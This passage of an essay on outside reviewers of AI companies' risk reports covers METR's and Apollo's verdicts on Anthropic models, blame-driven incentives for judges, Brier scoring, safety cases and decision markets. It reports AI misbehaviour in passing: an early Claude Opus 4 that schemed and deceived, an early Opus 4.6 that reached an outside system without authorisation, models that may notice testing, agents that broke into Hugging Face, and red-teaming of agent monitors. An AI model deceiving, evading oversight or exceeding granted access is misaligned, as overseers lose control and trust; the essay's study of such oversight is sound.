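In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues published the first report in the series, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. They concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that substantially contribute to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on an unredacted copy of the report, interviews with key employees and written answers about assumptions the argument depended on.

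METR graded each claim's evidence and reasoning separately, then said whether it agreed with the claim. It agreed with the overall conclusion, and with Anthropic's view that each of nine routes to catastrophe, such as poisoning the training data of a future model, added little risk. It only "mostly" agreed with the broader claims that Claude Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks and that it probably had no stable dangerous goals. METR thought it unlikely, but possible in theory, that the model was doing a good deal of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that the tests would miss.

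An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the final version listed 3 and 9. METR explains that Anthropic's published report dealt with many of the original objections, that Anthropic answered others in conversation or in writing, and that some of the remaining issues were new. A useful review should lead to changes like these, but an outsider who saw only the totals couldn't tell whether the reviewer had simply backed down.

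In early 2026 METR reviewed two versions of a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, one dated 11 February and a revision it received on 3 March. In its review of the revision, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR found the evidence generally clear but wanted more analysis in places. According to a machine-written summary on PulseAugur, a news aggregator, METR broadly accepted that the risk was low but was concerned that the model might recognise when it was being tested, which would weaken the results.

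A few months later, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) disclosed that an early version of Opus 4.6 had gained unauthorised access to a real outside system in January. An evaluation partner's misconfigured test had connected the model to the open internet while telling it that it was in a simulation. The disclosure could have embarrassed a reviewer, but the incident doesn't refute a verdict that *catastrophic* risk is low, and it doesn't seem to have brought METR any blame. Anthropic had found the missing transcripts while collecting material to share with METR, so a review can evidently be useful even if the reviewer never rejects anything.

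METR was much more critical in May 2026. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate to establish this. The report relied on a survey of how people at Anthropic used the model, which had too few respondents and overly coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a no, and had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it.

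METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. It said it would probably have rejected the conclusion without that evidence. METR's updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) still found that Anthropic's case did not adequately support the conclusion.

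A panel that could only endorse or reject would have struggled with this case. METR endorsed Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was acceptable, but it rejected the argument for that conclusion, if rejection means "not shown to work". Judges who agree on every fact could therefore vote in opposite ways if the organisers don't say whether they are asking about the argument or the conclusion. METR also supplied some of the missing evidence itself, whereas a stricter judge would have sent the report back and waited for a better one.

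In August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low to low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) pointed out at the time that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, could request an outside review but had not done so.

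Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) described their review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, as relatively lightweight because they relied only on the company's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication. It made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions while Anthropic reviewed the text. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi wrote that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

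METR had far more access for its next review, on the automation of research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed a threshold intended to give early warning. According to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR read her colleagues' findings alongside Anthropic's policy and thought the company had already crossed its threshold for a "dramatic acceleration" of research.

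Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish responded that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised a company analysis and new safety measures. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes him as saying, "We redacted a lot." He accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details would help competitors go faster. His reason may be a good one, but the redactions mean that outsiders have to take part of METR's verdict on trust and would find it hard to work out later whether the reviewers had made a mistake.

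### Apollo's advice not to deploy

Apollo Research, another outside safety group, came closest to a public rejection. Anthropic hired Apollo to test an early version of Claude Opus 4 before releasing the model in May 2025. Apollo advised against deploying that version because it schemed and deceived so often. Anthropic disclosed this advice in its safety report (Fortune, 2025).

Anthropic then released a later version of the model. One reader of the safety report thought the company should have hired Apollo again to test that version. Without a second test, Apollo never had to say whether the changes were good enough.

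Apollo's rejection was never tested, because Anthropic didn't release the early version to the public. Nobody can say how much harm that version would have done, so Apollo may have prevented serious trouble or may have been too alarmed by an unfinished model. The later version's record can't show which, because Anthropic had changed the model. Apollo therefore risked little blame for being wrong, though it gave unwelcome advice to the company that had hired it.

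### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators continuous access to the company, much like an employee's. He said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed days later that assessors should have "editorial independence". But both companies were still seeking strict control over publication on 5 October, according to two people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports.

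Anthropic announced terms with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may criticise those redactions publicly as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

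These terms are better than METR had before. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) came from a pilot earlier in the year that covered several developers, in which companies had no right to approve the industry-wide publication. METR called this an improvement on earlier arrangements but said the pilot was "not designed to provide robust accountability".

Newer evaluators get less freedom. At the lowest of three levels of access, they investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is at this level and is reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after that review. SecureBio therefore knows that the company it is judging will decide whether it gets them, however fair Anthropic intends to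 be.

Anthropic has also chosen Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as an embedded evaluator. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) said the two companies each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work, and acknowledged that nobody had yet set standards for what such evaluators should see or how they should report. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reported that Anthropic will pay Accenture, though Anthropic said pooled or government funding would be better.

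The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and several AI companies signed in late September 2026, could create more such judges. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. But the accord is one page long and doesn't specify how the reviews should work. Trump called it "morally binding", which leaves each company free to decide what counts as compliance.

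Illinois SB 315 would legally require audits, so a company couldn't drop them as easily as a voluntary pledge. But a legal requirement doesn't make auditors strict. Audits of US public companies are also compulsory, and their auditors became more lenient when their liability fell. It matters more who chooses the auditor, who can dismiss it, and whether it faces any penalty for passing a developer it should have failed.

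### Pressure to say yes

The blame models assume that a judge loses nothing by rejecting a scheme. But reviewers who reject an AI company's scheme can lose the access they need to do their job. This risk lowers their threshold for endorsing a scheme, just as a fee lowers a rating agency's. With f = 9 and s = 1, if a rejection is certain to end access worth 4 to the reviewer, the threshold falls from 0.9 to (9 − 4) / 10, or 0.5.

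Two reviewers have acknowledged a related pressure. In August 2026 METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, reported on an attack in which AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face. They had planned a two-day visit but spent six days over three visits after noticing gaps in the data. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. But according to Reuters, they said their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report were influenced by the risk of deterring developers from inviting outside evaluators after serious incidents.

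This is good evidence that reviewers think about access, because they had no obvious reason to admit it. It is weaker evidence that concern about access affects their verdicts. The reviewers described choices about presentation, and said that apart from redacted non-public information, they had removed nothing important to their conclusions because of OpenAI's feedback. Their motive was also partly public-spirited. A reviewer who values future access because it will help prevent harm may reasonably phrase criticism with care. But the reviewer could reason the same way at every later review, including one where they ought to tell the company to stop.

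In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too closely tied to Anthropic, too small, and dependent on access that Anthropic can withdraw. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants would disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic.

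Money is probably a smaller problem for METR than for a commercial evaluator. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it should survive without any one developer's fee. It still depends on developers for access. More than 200 researchers have signed a public letter in which evaluators ask for control of their own findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

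A developer can also release a system that a reviewer has rejected. The outcome then tests the reviewer's judgment, but it can mislead people when the danger is rare and extreme. Suppose a system has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and the social threshold is 0.999. The reviewer should advise against releasing it. If the developer ignores that advice, there will be no catastrophe 99 times out of 100, and the reviewer will look like an alarmist even though the advice was correct. After a few such warnings, the developer could easily argue for hiring someone more sensible.

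### Are today's reviewers too strict or too lenient?

Reviewers have endorsed some reports, contrary to the most extreme version of the blame theory, which predicts that they would endorse none. METR has publicly agreed five times that a catastrophic risk was low, if the secondhand accounts of its March and October 2026 reviews are right. Apollo advised against deployment once. These cases are too few to establish how often reviewers endorse reports. A reviewer who endorsed only 55% of all reports would still endorse five in a row about 5% of the time. METR's five verdicts also came from one organisation judging one developer, often on closely related models, so they are weaker evidence than five independent cases would be.

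No one can yet tell whether the verdicts were right, either. The absence of a catastrophe is consistent with a risk of one in ten thousand, but also with much larger risks. If METR had missed a 5% chance of catastrophe in each of the five cases, there would still have been about a 77% chance that none occurred. METR may also have been right each time, in which case agreeing five times was neither strict nor lenient.

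The details of the reviews are more informative than the count. METR told Anthropic that its evidence was inadequate, and later that it might have missed its own warning threshold. A reviewer anxious to please would probably have avoided both findings. METR and Redwood staff have also spent weeks attacking OpenAI's systems for monitoring its AI agents, and a METR employee did the same at Anthropic. They found new weaknesses at both companies. Bad news of this kind is easier to deliver because a working attack proves the point, much as a counterexample did in the latent-knowledge contest.

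On balance, reviewers today seem more likely to be too lenient than too cautious. The evidence for this comes more from their working conditions, such as the redactions, the approval rights and the fear of losing access, than from verdicts that turned out to be wrong. These conditions could make a reviewer milder without leaving any trace in the published text.

These reviewers could also say yes partly because the models were still limited, which won't last. In its 2025 review of Claude Opus 4, METR relied partly on the model's limited abilities, and fully agreed with Anthropic that it was unreliable on long, complex tasks. A model that can't carry out a complicated plan is fairly safe whatever its goals are. Judges of a scheme for aligning superintelligence would have to decide whether the system's goals were safe. Even for Opus 4, METR only mostly agreed with Anthropic on that question.

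## Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no

When a judge votes against a scheme, the organisers learn little about what the judge thinks of it. The judge may give it an even chance of working, or may think it 98% likely to work but want 99% before endorsing it. A vote combines the judge's probability that the scheme works with the judge's view of how high that probability needs to be. In the models of blame, blame makes judges set this threshold too high. Organisers could therefore ask judges only for the probability and let somebody else decide what is high enough.

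The psychologists Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, proposed a similar division of labour for US intelligence. Critics had blamed the agencies for missing the attacks of 11 September 2001, and then for getting the facts wrong about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. Tetlock and Mellers argue that agencies respond to this kind of blame by lowering and then raising their threshold for issuing a warning, without getting any better at telling real threats from imaginary ones. They would have analysts state probabilities, score those probabilities for accuracy, and let policy makers decide how much each kind of mistake matters.

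On an alignment panel, the body responsible for the consequences, such as a prize's funder or a legislature, would estimate how much harm each kind of error would do and set the social threshold. It should do this before it sees the judges' probabilities, so that it can't pick a threshold to get the answer it wants. Suppose the judges give a scheme a 0.95 probability of working, the body requires 0.9, and the scheme fails. The judges can then point out that they warned of a 5% chance of failure and that the body decided to accept it.

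Whoever has to decide how much risk is acceptable may not want the job. Tetlock and Mellers note that few politicians would want to be seen tolerating any chance of a missed radiological attack on an American city, even though zero tolerance, strictly applied, would mean accepting unlimited false alarms. A minister who announced that a 1-in-1,000 chance of human extinction was acceptable would be in at least as much trouble, and so would have good reason to hand the question back to the experts.

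The judges also need a question with a definite answer. Tetlock and Mellers suggest checking whether a clairvoyant could answer the question without asking what you meant. "Does this scheme solve alignment?" fails that test. "If this company trains its next model with this scheme, will the model cause more than $1 billion of damage against its operators' instructions within five years?" comes much closer to passing, although people will disagree about whether it is the right question.

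### How to score a probability

Organisers need to give judges a reason to report the probability they actually believe, and a *proper scoring rule* does this. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define a rule as proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe, and as strictly proper if any other statement gets a worse expected score.

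The best-known example comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that scoring systems tempted forecasters to work out which forecast would score well instead of what the weather would do. His remedy was to penalise the squared error. Write q for the probability that the judge states. The *Brier score* is then (1 − q)² if the scheme works and q² if it fails, and lower is better. (Brier added up the errors for both outcomes, which doubles every number but changes nothing else.)

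If the judge believes the scheme works with probability p, the expected score is

p × (1 − q)² + (1 − p) × q² = p × (1 − p) + (q − p)².

The judge can't change p × (1 − p), which reflects real uncertainty about the scheme. The other term is zero when q = p and positive otherwise. A judge who believes 0.9 and states 0.9 expects to lose 0.09. Stating 0.7 raises the expected loss to 0.13, and claiming certainty raises it to 0.10.

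Squaring the error removes the incentive to exaggerate. If organisers penalised the absolute error instead, a judge who believed the probability was 0.9 would expect a penalty of 0.18 for reporting 0.9 but only 0.10 for reporting 1.

Brier illustrated his score with ten real forecasts of rain. It rained on three of the occasions, so a forecaster who said "30%" every time would have scored 0.21 on the scale used here. The actual forecaster scored about 0.095 by giving rain a high probability on the wet occasions and a low one on the dry occasions.

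Scores also avoid part of the problem with large panels, where a single vote hardly matters. Each judge's score depends on their own probability, so the incentive to get it right is as strong on a panel of a hundred as on a panel of five.

### Blame distorts the number as well

A proper scoring rule gives judges a reason to be honest only if the score is all they care about. The calculation below adds a simple assumption about blame to Brier's score, and it isn't from Brier or from Gneiting and Raftery.

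Suppose that a failed scheme costs the judge k × q in blame on top of the score, so that a judge who sounded more confident suffers more. Suppose also that somebody will try the scheme whatever the judge says, since a score needs an outcome. The judge's expected loss is now

p × (1 − q)² + (1 − p) × (q² + k × q),

and the value of q that minimises it is

q = p − (1 − p) × k / 2,

or zero if that is negative. With k = 4, a judge who believes 0.9 does best by stating 0.7.

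The result is easier to read as a chance of failure. The judge reports the chance of failure they believe, multiplied by 1 + k/2. With k = 4 the multiplier is 3, so a judge who believes the chance is 10% reports 30%, and one who believes it is 0.1% reports 0.3%. The judge's excess caution now affects the probability they report instead of their threshold for saying yes. If the body requires a 0.9 probability of success, the judge won't report that until they privately believe it is about 0.967.

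If every judge had the same k and the body knew it, this would do little harm. With k = 4, for example, the body could divide each stated chance of failure by three to recover the honest figure. This wouldn't work for judges who state a zero chance of success, which is the best choice for anyone who believes the chance is two-thirds or less. But k depends on a judge's job, reputation and nerves, and nobody can look it up. The table gives the beliefs that could lead a judge to state a 0.7 chance of success.

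| Blame factor (k) | What a judge who states 0.7 believes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.95 |

Organisers can reduce the distortion by tying more money to the score. If they make the score ten times as valuable to the judge and the blame stays the same, k falls from 4 to 0.4, and the judge who believes the probability is 0.9 states 0.88. As with a bonus for success, the sum has to be larger for judges with greater reputations.

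The problem is worse if the judges know the threshold a scheme must reach to pass. Suppose the threshold is 0.9 and judges are blamed for a failure only if their number was high enough to pass the scheme. A judge who believes 0.92 but states 0.89 worsens their expected Brier score by 0.03², or 0.0009, and avoids an 8% chance of blame. The judge gains by understating if being blamed is as bad for them as adding more than about 0.011 to their Brier score, roughly a hundredth of the worst possible score. For schemes near the threshold, judges are then effectively voting yes or no again.

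The body could deal with this by fixing the threshold in advance but keeping it secret until the judges have reported. They might still guess it, especially if it's widely known how much harm each of the two errors would do, but a judge who is unsure of the threshold can't be sure of reporting a probability just below it.

### Whether people forgive a forecaster who gave odds

A stated probability might also reduce the blame itself. A judge who gave a scheme a 90% chance of working has admitted in advance that it could fail. Tetlock and Mellers point out that a single outcome can refute only forecasts of 0% or 100%. Writing the number down should also help against hindsight bias. Investigators may still say that the judge ought to have seen a 30% chance of failure instead of 10%, but they can't misremember what the judge wrote.

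Intelligence analysts don't seem to have found numerical probabilities reassuring. According to Tetlock and Mellers, most intelligence estimates describe likelihood in vague words, which is a sensible defence for people who expect capricious blame. Readers can't tell whether "quite possible" means one chance in ten or seven in ten, so they can't easily show that the analyst was wrong.

Experiments suggest that a vague word protects a forecaster less than a number does. In *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur*, Jenkins, Harris and Lark asked 291 people to read a volcanologist's forecast of how far lava would flow. Depending on the version, the forecast said the lava was "unlikely" to travel 3.5 km, gave a "20% likelihood" that it would, or used both the word and the number. The lava then flowed further than 3.5 km. The volcanologist lost credibility in every version, but lost the least with the number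 alone and the most with the word alone. Adding the number in brackets after the word didn't help much.

Endorsing a scheme is different from forecasting a disaster that you consider unlikely, because an endorsement is a forecast that something good will probably happen. Collins and Mandel (2019) also tested forecasts of that kind in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*. They asked 258 people, and then another 601, to imagine following a financial adviser's forecast about a stock. When the adviser said the stock was unlikely to rise and it rose, people again thought better of an adviser who had used a number. When the adviser said it was "likely" to rise, or had "about a 70% chance" (75% in the second experiment), and it fell, using a number made no detectable difference to what people thought of the adviser.

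Collins and Mandel argue that this happens because people hear a forecast as advice. "Likely" and "70%" both sound like a recommendation to buy, and people blame the adviser for bad advice however carefully it was worded. "Unlikely" sounds like a recommendation not to buy, while "a 20% chance" is ambiguous, so the adviser who used the number seems to have been less wrong. Once Collins and Mandel accounted for how clear the implied advice was and whether it had turned out well, the forecast's numerical error had almost no relation to the adviser's credibility.

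If people treat a judge's 90% the same way, they will read it as "use this scheme" and blame the judge if the scheme fails. But the evidence is indirect. The high forecasts in these experiments were 70% and 75%, lower than any panel would want. Each experiment used only one high number, so we can't tell from the results whether people blame a forecaster who said 95% more than one who said 75%, as the assumption behind k requires. Collins and Mandel also combined blame with ratings of trust and accuracy. And the participants were members of the public reading about imaginary advisers, whereas a judge's colleagues would understand probabilities and know the judge.

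The experiments don't quite refute the intelligence analysts either. "Likely" is a fairly plain word, and no experiment described here tested an estimate as vague as the one Tetlock and Mellers invented as a typical example. In their example, North Korea will probably carry on as before, but its policy could shift sharply in either direction, so no outcome could prove the estimate wrong.

Wording might give a judge some protection. "A 90% chance of working" and "a 10% chance of failing" express the same belief, but the second is more like the volcano forecast, where giving a number did help. This would need testing on judges before anyone relied on it, though asking every judge for the chance of failure would take no extra work. Jenkins and colleagues also report a 2010 experiment by Dieckmann and others in which people blamed a forecaster less for a wrong forecast about terrorism when the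 forecast gave a range instead of a single percentage. But a range is harder to score, and in Jenkins and colleagues' own experiments ranges did no better than single numbers.

### Confidence in safety cases

Anthropic's and METR's verdicts on catastrophic risk use words such as "low" and "very low", which readers could interpret very differently. When Collins and Mandel asked people to translate "unlikely" into a percentage, the average answer was 48%. A body with a threshold of 0.999 needs to know whether "low" means 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000.

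The most developed attempts to assign a probability concern *safety cases*, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A safety case starts from a top-level claim, such as "deploying this system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk", and breaks it into smaller claims until each rests on evidence. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to work out how confident a reader should be in the top-level claim. They used Assurance 2.0, a method by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby that checks the logic, then searches for *defeaters* (reasons to doubt a step), and finally assigns probabilities.

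They took one small part of a published template, the claim that a company could detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take its system offline within seven days. This requires monitoring to catch the attack within a day, staff to update the safety case within five days, and the company to switch the system off within one more. Each of these three steps relies on a supporting assumption, and so does the inference from them to the overall claim, which makes seven components in all.

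Barrett and colleagues assigned illustrative probabilities of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8 to the three main steps, and further probabilities to the assumptions. Multiplying them all gave a confidence of 0.2 in the claim. A more conservative method adds up the probabilities that each step or assumption is wrong. These came to more than 1, so that method gave a confidence of zero.

For this one fragment to reach 95%, each of its seven components would need about 99.3%, because seven doubts of 0.7% add up to about 5%. According to the paper, this would be extremely difficult to achieve for any of the claims. A complete safety case also has many more components. For the fragment to reach 99.9%, each component could have at most about a 1-in-7,000 chance of being wrong.

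These figures are probably too pessimistic. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the components are independent and that the claim needs all of them. But all three steps might depend on the same team and budget, so they would tend to succeed or fail together, and a better argument could offer several separate routes to the same conclusion. Multiplying also penalises thoroughness, because each added assumption lowers the result. Bloomfield and Rushby allow assessors to adjust the result by hand to compensate, but then the final number again depends on the assessor's judgement, and therefore on the assessor's fears. They recommend using these probabilities mainly for less critical systems.

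A judge asked for a probability may also give the wrong one. Barrett and colleagues distinguish the probability stated in a claim from confidence in the argument for that claim. Suppose a safety case argues that a scheme has at most a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing. A judge is 95% confident that the argument is sound, and puts the chance of failure at 20% if it isn't. The overall chance is then 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.2, or about 1.1%. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong, so a judge who reported only the 1 in 1,000 would make the scheme look about eleven times safer than they believed it was. Organisers should ask for the overall chance of failure.

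Barrett and colleagues also suggest getting the component probabilities from AI language models. They adapted the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates, compare them and revise them, by replacing the experts with language models. They ran the procedure ten times and reported the average and the spread. A language model has no career to lose, so blame shouldn't distort its estimates as it does a judge's. But even if the ten runs give similar answers, those answers could be wrong, and somebody still has to decide whether to rely on them.

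Later work hasn't produced a trustworthy number for a top-level claim. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a review of Google DeepMind's argument that a model lacked the abilities it would need to pursue hidden aims. DeepMind hadn't analysed how much confidence its claims needed, and the reviewers didn't pursue the question because too many objections that could defeat the argument were still unanswered. They recommend asking developers how confident they are in the top-level claim, or at least which parts of the argument they consider weakest. Ideally, reviewers would form their own view of the weak points first.

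*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) considers a case that reuses DeepMind's argument and finds it too immature for any confidence figure. It also cites later work by Barrett's group, according to which the test tasks in DeepMind's argument only weakly supported the claims that matter in deployment, such as the claim that the model is less stealthy than a top human expert.

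Some developers may prefer to ask for a comparison. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes claims that a system is at least as safe as an earlier version, for use when nobody can quantify safety in absolute terms. Such claims suit a panel choosing between a new scheme and whatever developers already use. But they don't give the panel a probability to compare with a threshold of 0.999, and the first superintelligence would have no earlier version.

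### Too few schemes to check a 99%

A forecaster is *calibrated* if the things they call 80% likely happen 80% of the time, and so on for every other probability. People are often badly calibrated on hard questions, usually because they are too confident. Tetlock and Mellers name weather forecasters and racetrack handicappers as two of the few groups who do well, and both groups find out quickly and repeatedly whether they were right.

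Weather forecasters weren't always well calibrated. Brier checked 85 forecasts of rain against what happened. When the forecaster had put the chance at 80% or more, it rained about half the time. Brier could see the problem and tell the forecaster to adjust because each forecast had a clear outcome within hours.

An alignment panel would have nothing like this. Suppose it gives every scheme it endorses a 99% chance of success. If its real success rate were only 90%, ten endorsements in a row would still all succeed about 35% of the time. Ruling out a success rate below 99%, with the usual 5% chance of error, would take 299 successes in a row. Ruling out a rate below 99.9% would take nearly 3,000. A failure wouldn't prove the panel overconfident either, since even a calibrated panel would see at least one in its first ten endorsements about 10% of the time.

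Organisers could build a track record faster by asking the same judges questions that can be settled sooner, such as whether a scheme will survive three months of attacks by a hostile research team. A judge who does badly on fifty such questions probably shouldn't be rating schemes for superintelligence. Doing well is weaker evidence that a judge is fit to rate them, because the questions concern systems that people can test safely and would mostly involve probabilities well below 99%.

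Without a track record, the body can't tell how to correct the judges' estimates. Overconfidence raises a judge's stated chance of success and fear of blame lowers it, and both could easily affect the same judge. A body that assumed its judges were timid and divided every stated chance of failure by three would make a serious mistake if they were actually overconfident.

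## Scoring wrong rejections as well as wrong endorsements

Organisers can't score a judge's stated probability that a scheme will work until they know whether it did, and they normally never find out if the panel rejects it. A judge who rejects everything therefore escapes every penalty. Organisers could try to change this by checking what rejected schemes would have done and penalising wrong rejections as well as wrong endorsements. Identifying wrong rejections is much harder than choosing the size of each penalty, which takes a little arithmetic.

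### How large each penalty should be

Symmetric scoring could mean that both errors carry the same penalty, or that each carries a penalty in proportion to the harm it does. Suppose organisers charge a judge A for a false endorsement and B for a false rejection, and always learn the truth. A judge who cares only about these penalties endorses when

p ≥ A / (A + B).

With equal penalties, the threshold is 0.5, so the judge endorses a scheme that is 60% likely to work. If a false endorsement does 999 times as much harm as a false rejection, the expected harm is 0.4 × 999, or about 400, from endorsing that scheme and 0.6 from rejecting it. To reproduce the social threshold, the penalties A and B need to be in the same ratio as E and R, the social harms of the two errors.

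Real judges also face blame that the organisers didn't choose, so the penalties have to offset it. The judge in the table loses 99 from a visible failure and gains 1 from a visible success, so their threshold is 0.99.

| Harm of a false endorsement relative to a false rejection | Social threshold | What organisers should add |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 1 | 0.9 | A penalty of 10 for a false rejection |
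| 99 to 1 | 0.99 | Nothing |
| 999 to 1 | 0.999 | A penalty of 900 for a false endorsement |

Scoring both errors can therefore make a panel stricter. In the 9-to-1 case, a penalty of 10 for a wrong rejection has the same effect on the threshold as the bonus of 10 for success, but the organisers can award the bonus without testing any rejected scheme.

If judges state probabilities and somebody else applies the threshold, the Brier score treats both outcomes alike without lowering the threshold to 0.5. But it hardly penalises small errors near certainty. A judge who believes 0.99 and states 0.999 worsens their expected score by 0.009², or about 0.00008. If a wrong endorsement does harm E = 999 and a wrong rejection does harm R = 1, that misstatement is enough to get a scheme endorsed with an expected harm of 9.99, when the expected harm of rejecting it was 0.99. Penalties proportional to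 E and R would make the judge's expected penalty reflect that difference.

### Why honest forecasts need every option to have a chance

Economists and computer scientists encountered the problem of missing outcomes in *decision markets*. In an ordinary prediction market, experts take turns forecasting an event, and each earns a reward for improving on the previous forecast. In a decision market, they forecast what would happen under each of several options, and the client picks one. Robin Hanson, who proposed these markets in 1999, suggested cancelling the rewards for the options the client didn't pick.

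Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2010 that cancelling forecasts about options that aren't chosen gives experts a reason to lie. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, illustrate this with a company choosing between solar and wind power. The market gives solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The last expert to forecast agrees about wind but believes that solar's chance is only 1/3. If the expert says so, the company picks wind, and the expert earns nothing because the solar forecast is cancelled and the wind forecast hasn't changed. If the expert corrects the solar forecast but also claims that wind has no chance, the company picks solar, the worse investment, and the expert can expect a reward of 2/9 for the correction.

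A judge of alignment schemes could do the same by disparaging a promising scheme so that developers instead test another from which the judge has more to gain.

Chen and colleagues prove in their Theorem 4.1 that no scoring formula can fix this unless every option has some chance of being the one the client takes. Imagine two experts who disagree only about an option that the client will certainly not take. Whatever they report, they expect identical scores, because nobody will observe the thing they disagree about. No formula can then make honesty the best policy for both of them. (With a single expert there are exceptions, which Chen and colleagues think unlikely to be useful in practice.)

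If every option has some chance of being tried, organisers can correct the scores by dividing each one by that chance. Suppose they draw lots and try 5% of rejected schemes. They multiply the scores for those schemes by 20, and since 0.05 × 20 = 1, judges expect the same score as if every rejected scheme were tried. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. Students will prepare for all the questions if any of them might be graded and the ones less likely to be graded carry extra weight.

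The client can make the chance of trying a rejected scheme as small as it likes, but the weights grow as the chance shrinks. A penalty of 10 for a false rejection becomes 200 if organisers try 5% of rejected schemes, and 10,000 if they try one in a thousand. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) points out that small chances make experts' rewards highly variable and expose the client to large losses in the worst case. Chen and colleagues assume that experts don't mind risk, but a real judge who faced a small chance of a ruinous penalty would probably decline to serve.

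The client must also be willing to occasionally carry out an option it has just learned is a bad idea. This is awkward even for ordinary business decisions. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) gives loans and construction projects as cases where the need to randomise is an obstacle to using decision markets at all.

Randomly deploying rejected schemes to score the rejections would be indefensible for a dangerous AI system. Suppose a scheme has a 0.9 chance of working, and its failure would do 999 times as much harm as a false rejection. If a false rejection counts as one unit of harm, rejecting the scheme has an expected harm of 0.9, and deploying it has an expected harm of 99.9. A lottery that deployed 5% of rejected schemes would raise the expected harm of rejection to 5.85. After twenty such rejections, there would be nearly a 10% chance that the lottery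 had caused a catastrophe.

Trying the schemes out wouldn't even produce unbiased scores. If a failure killed everyone, nobody would be left to reward the judges who had voted against the scheme. Judges would receive scores only for trials that went well, so every scored rejection would count as a mistake.

### Trials on weaker systems

Organisers can still pick rejected schemes at random to try if they run the trials on a small or well-contained model, where failure would waste little more than researchers' time. They would then set the probability of a trial, as the theory requires, and could make it high enough to keep the weights small.

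Such a trial tests whether the scheme works on the weak model. Suppose that out of 100 rejected schemes, 80 would work on the weak model, and only 30 of those would also work on the powerful system the certificate covers. If organisers tried all 100, they would mark 80 rejections as wrong, although 50 of them were right. Judges who wanted a good score would learn to endorse schemes that work only on the weak model. This is the more worrying error if Scher and colleagues are right that the hardest problems appear only in very capable systems. The opposite error is also possible, since a scheme might fail on a weak model only because the model isn't capable enough to follow its instructions.

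Organisers would do better to treat the trial as one of the short-term questions that build a track record, and to score judges only on the probability they gave that the scheme would pass it. Organisers could then see whether a judge usually gives a 70% chance to schemes that pass 90% of the time. This might still miss the effect of blame, because a judge who is candid about a minor experiment could be timid about the certificate, where their reputation is at stake.

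### Seeded cases

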